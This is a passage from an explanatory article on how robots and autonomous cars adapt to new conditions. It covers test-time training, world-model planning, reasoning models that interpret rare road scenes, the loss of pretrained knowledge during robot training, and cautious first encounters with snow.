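*EVOLVE-VLA* (2025) shortens this cycle with test-time training, which updates the policy's parameters while it works on the task. Nobody is there to judge the attempts, so a separate network estimates the task's progress from the camera images, and the policy learns from these estimates. In simulation, this raised the success rate on long tasks by 8.6 percentage points. On tasks for which the policy had no demonstrations, the rate rose from zero to 20.8 percent.

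Succeeding in a fifth of attempts is much better than never succeeding, but it is far too low a rate for a household. The simulated robot could also fail as often as it needed to because the scene reset after each attempt, whereas a bowl broken in a real kitchen stays broken. The progress estimates could also be wrong, in which case the robot would get better at the wrong thing.

A robot can also avoid physical trial and error by testing movements in a learned model of the world. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts how a movement will change the scene, using internal features rather than pictures. The robot receives an image of the goal, tests hundreds of possible movements in the model, and makes the one whose predicted result is closest to that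 image.

In laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and a box in 65 percent. Planning each movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated full video. Such planning also depends on accurate predictions for the place where the robot is working. A model that has learned only how wheels behave on dry ground will predict a normal stop on ice, and the robot will choose its movements based on that prediction.

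### Letting a reasoning model interpret the scene

A general reasoning model was trained on text that covers ice. It can also adapt without changing its parameters, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. Developers therefore use such models to interpret unfamiliar scenes and give instructions to a faster policy.

These models can recognize some rare road events. In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, Waymo researcher Hwang showed Google's Gemini a video of a flock of birds taking off in front of a car. Gemini described it and recommended slowing down and staying alert. In another clip, from a wet road at night, it correctly described a fallen scooter rider and identified a distant petrol station. But describing a scene is easier than driving through it, and two clips chosen for a talk can't establish how often Gemini would be right.

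Measured gains in driving are smaller than these clips might suggest. In Waymo's research paper *EMMA* (2024), having a Gemini-based model write out its reasoning before planning improved its planned paths by 6.7 percent, but the model needed too much computation for use in a moving car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports up to 12 percent better planning in difficult cases than a version that did not reason. Its delay in a test car was 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres. Smart Cities Dive gives a response time of under 100 milliseconds for one driverless system, so short reasoning can now be fast enough for traffic.

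Robot arms have gained more. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the robot-control model OpenVLA to write a plan, the next step and the positions of objects before each movement. This raised its success rate on tests with new objects, scenes and instructions by 28 percentage points. But the model wrote about 350 tokens (pieces of text) per movement instead of 7, which slowed it considerably.

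*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports ways to make reasoning policies three times as fast while still outperforming policies without reasoning. One is to train the policy to write out its reasoning, then skip that step during use. The success of this method suggests that some of the benefit comes from better training rather than from reasoning about the current scene. If so, the fast version may lose the part that would help most in an unforeseen situation.

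Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that processes sensor data and a slower one, trained using Gemini, that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The lane beside the fire may be physically clear but still a bad idea to drive through. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the same pairing. The company doesn't give a figure for how much the slower component improves safety.

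Waymo is also wary of relying on one model for everything. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't "hit refresh". A quick but wrong interpretation can be worse than none, so the faster system has to be able to reject advice that would cause a collision.

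### What robot training does to the model's knowledge

Training a VLA on robot movements can damage the knowledge and reasoning ability it gained in pretraining. *ChatVLA* (2025) tested several VLAs on questions about images. One designed to keep its pretrained knowledge scored six times as high on a set of college-level questions as the reasoning VLA built by Zawalski and colleagues. The two started from different models, so robot training may not account for the whole difference.

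According to the paper, robot training disrupts the links between images and words without erasing all the knowledge behind them. Mixing ordinary pictures and text back into the training restored much of the ability. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the damage instead. The part of a VLA that outputs movements usually starts with random parameters, and its early errors cause large, unhelpful changes in the pretrained part. They blocked those changes and trained the pretrained part on simplified movement codes and web data. The resulting policies learned faster and followed instructions better.

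Keeping the reasoning model separate avoids the problem, because nobody retrains it on movements, but its instructions are limited to what the policy can do. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, π0 usually attempted the right action but failed to finish most tasks, and a better interpreter would do little about that. A supervisor can tell the parcel robot to cross at half speed on snow, but the robot still won't get across if the policy's steering fails on snow at any speed.

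### Surviving the first encounter

Methods that adapt during use need some experience of the new condition, and the first experience can cause the damage. Cully's robot could fall over repeatedly, but a parcel robot whose brakes fail in front of a car may crash before it can adapt.

One solution is to make the robot's first encounter with snow a brief braking test on the pavement. If its tyres grip as well as a car's, a robot moving at half a metre per second needs about 2 centimetres to stop on dry ground and 5 on fresh snow. It can measure that difference at almost no risk. The road may be more slippery than the pavement, because car tyres polish snow into ice. The robot should therefore test again just beyond the kerb, where it can still reverse.

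A robot that slips can also warn the rest of its fleet, as Waymo's cars do with icy patches. This works for conditions that last and affect many robots, but it does little for a single loose horse, which will be gone before other robots can learn from the encounter.

Slow reasoning is less of a problem if the robot does it at the kerb, before crossing. It can also prepare for trouble then, for example by deciding how far across it must be to hurry to the far side instead of reversing.

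The remaining problem is an event that is both new and sudden. Suppose a slab of snow slides off a passing lorry and lands in front of the robot when it is halfway across the road. The robot has perhaps a second to respond. A good policy may treat the slab as an ordinary obstacle and steer around it, but if it doesn't, the robot has no time to experiment or to use a slower model to identify the slab.
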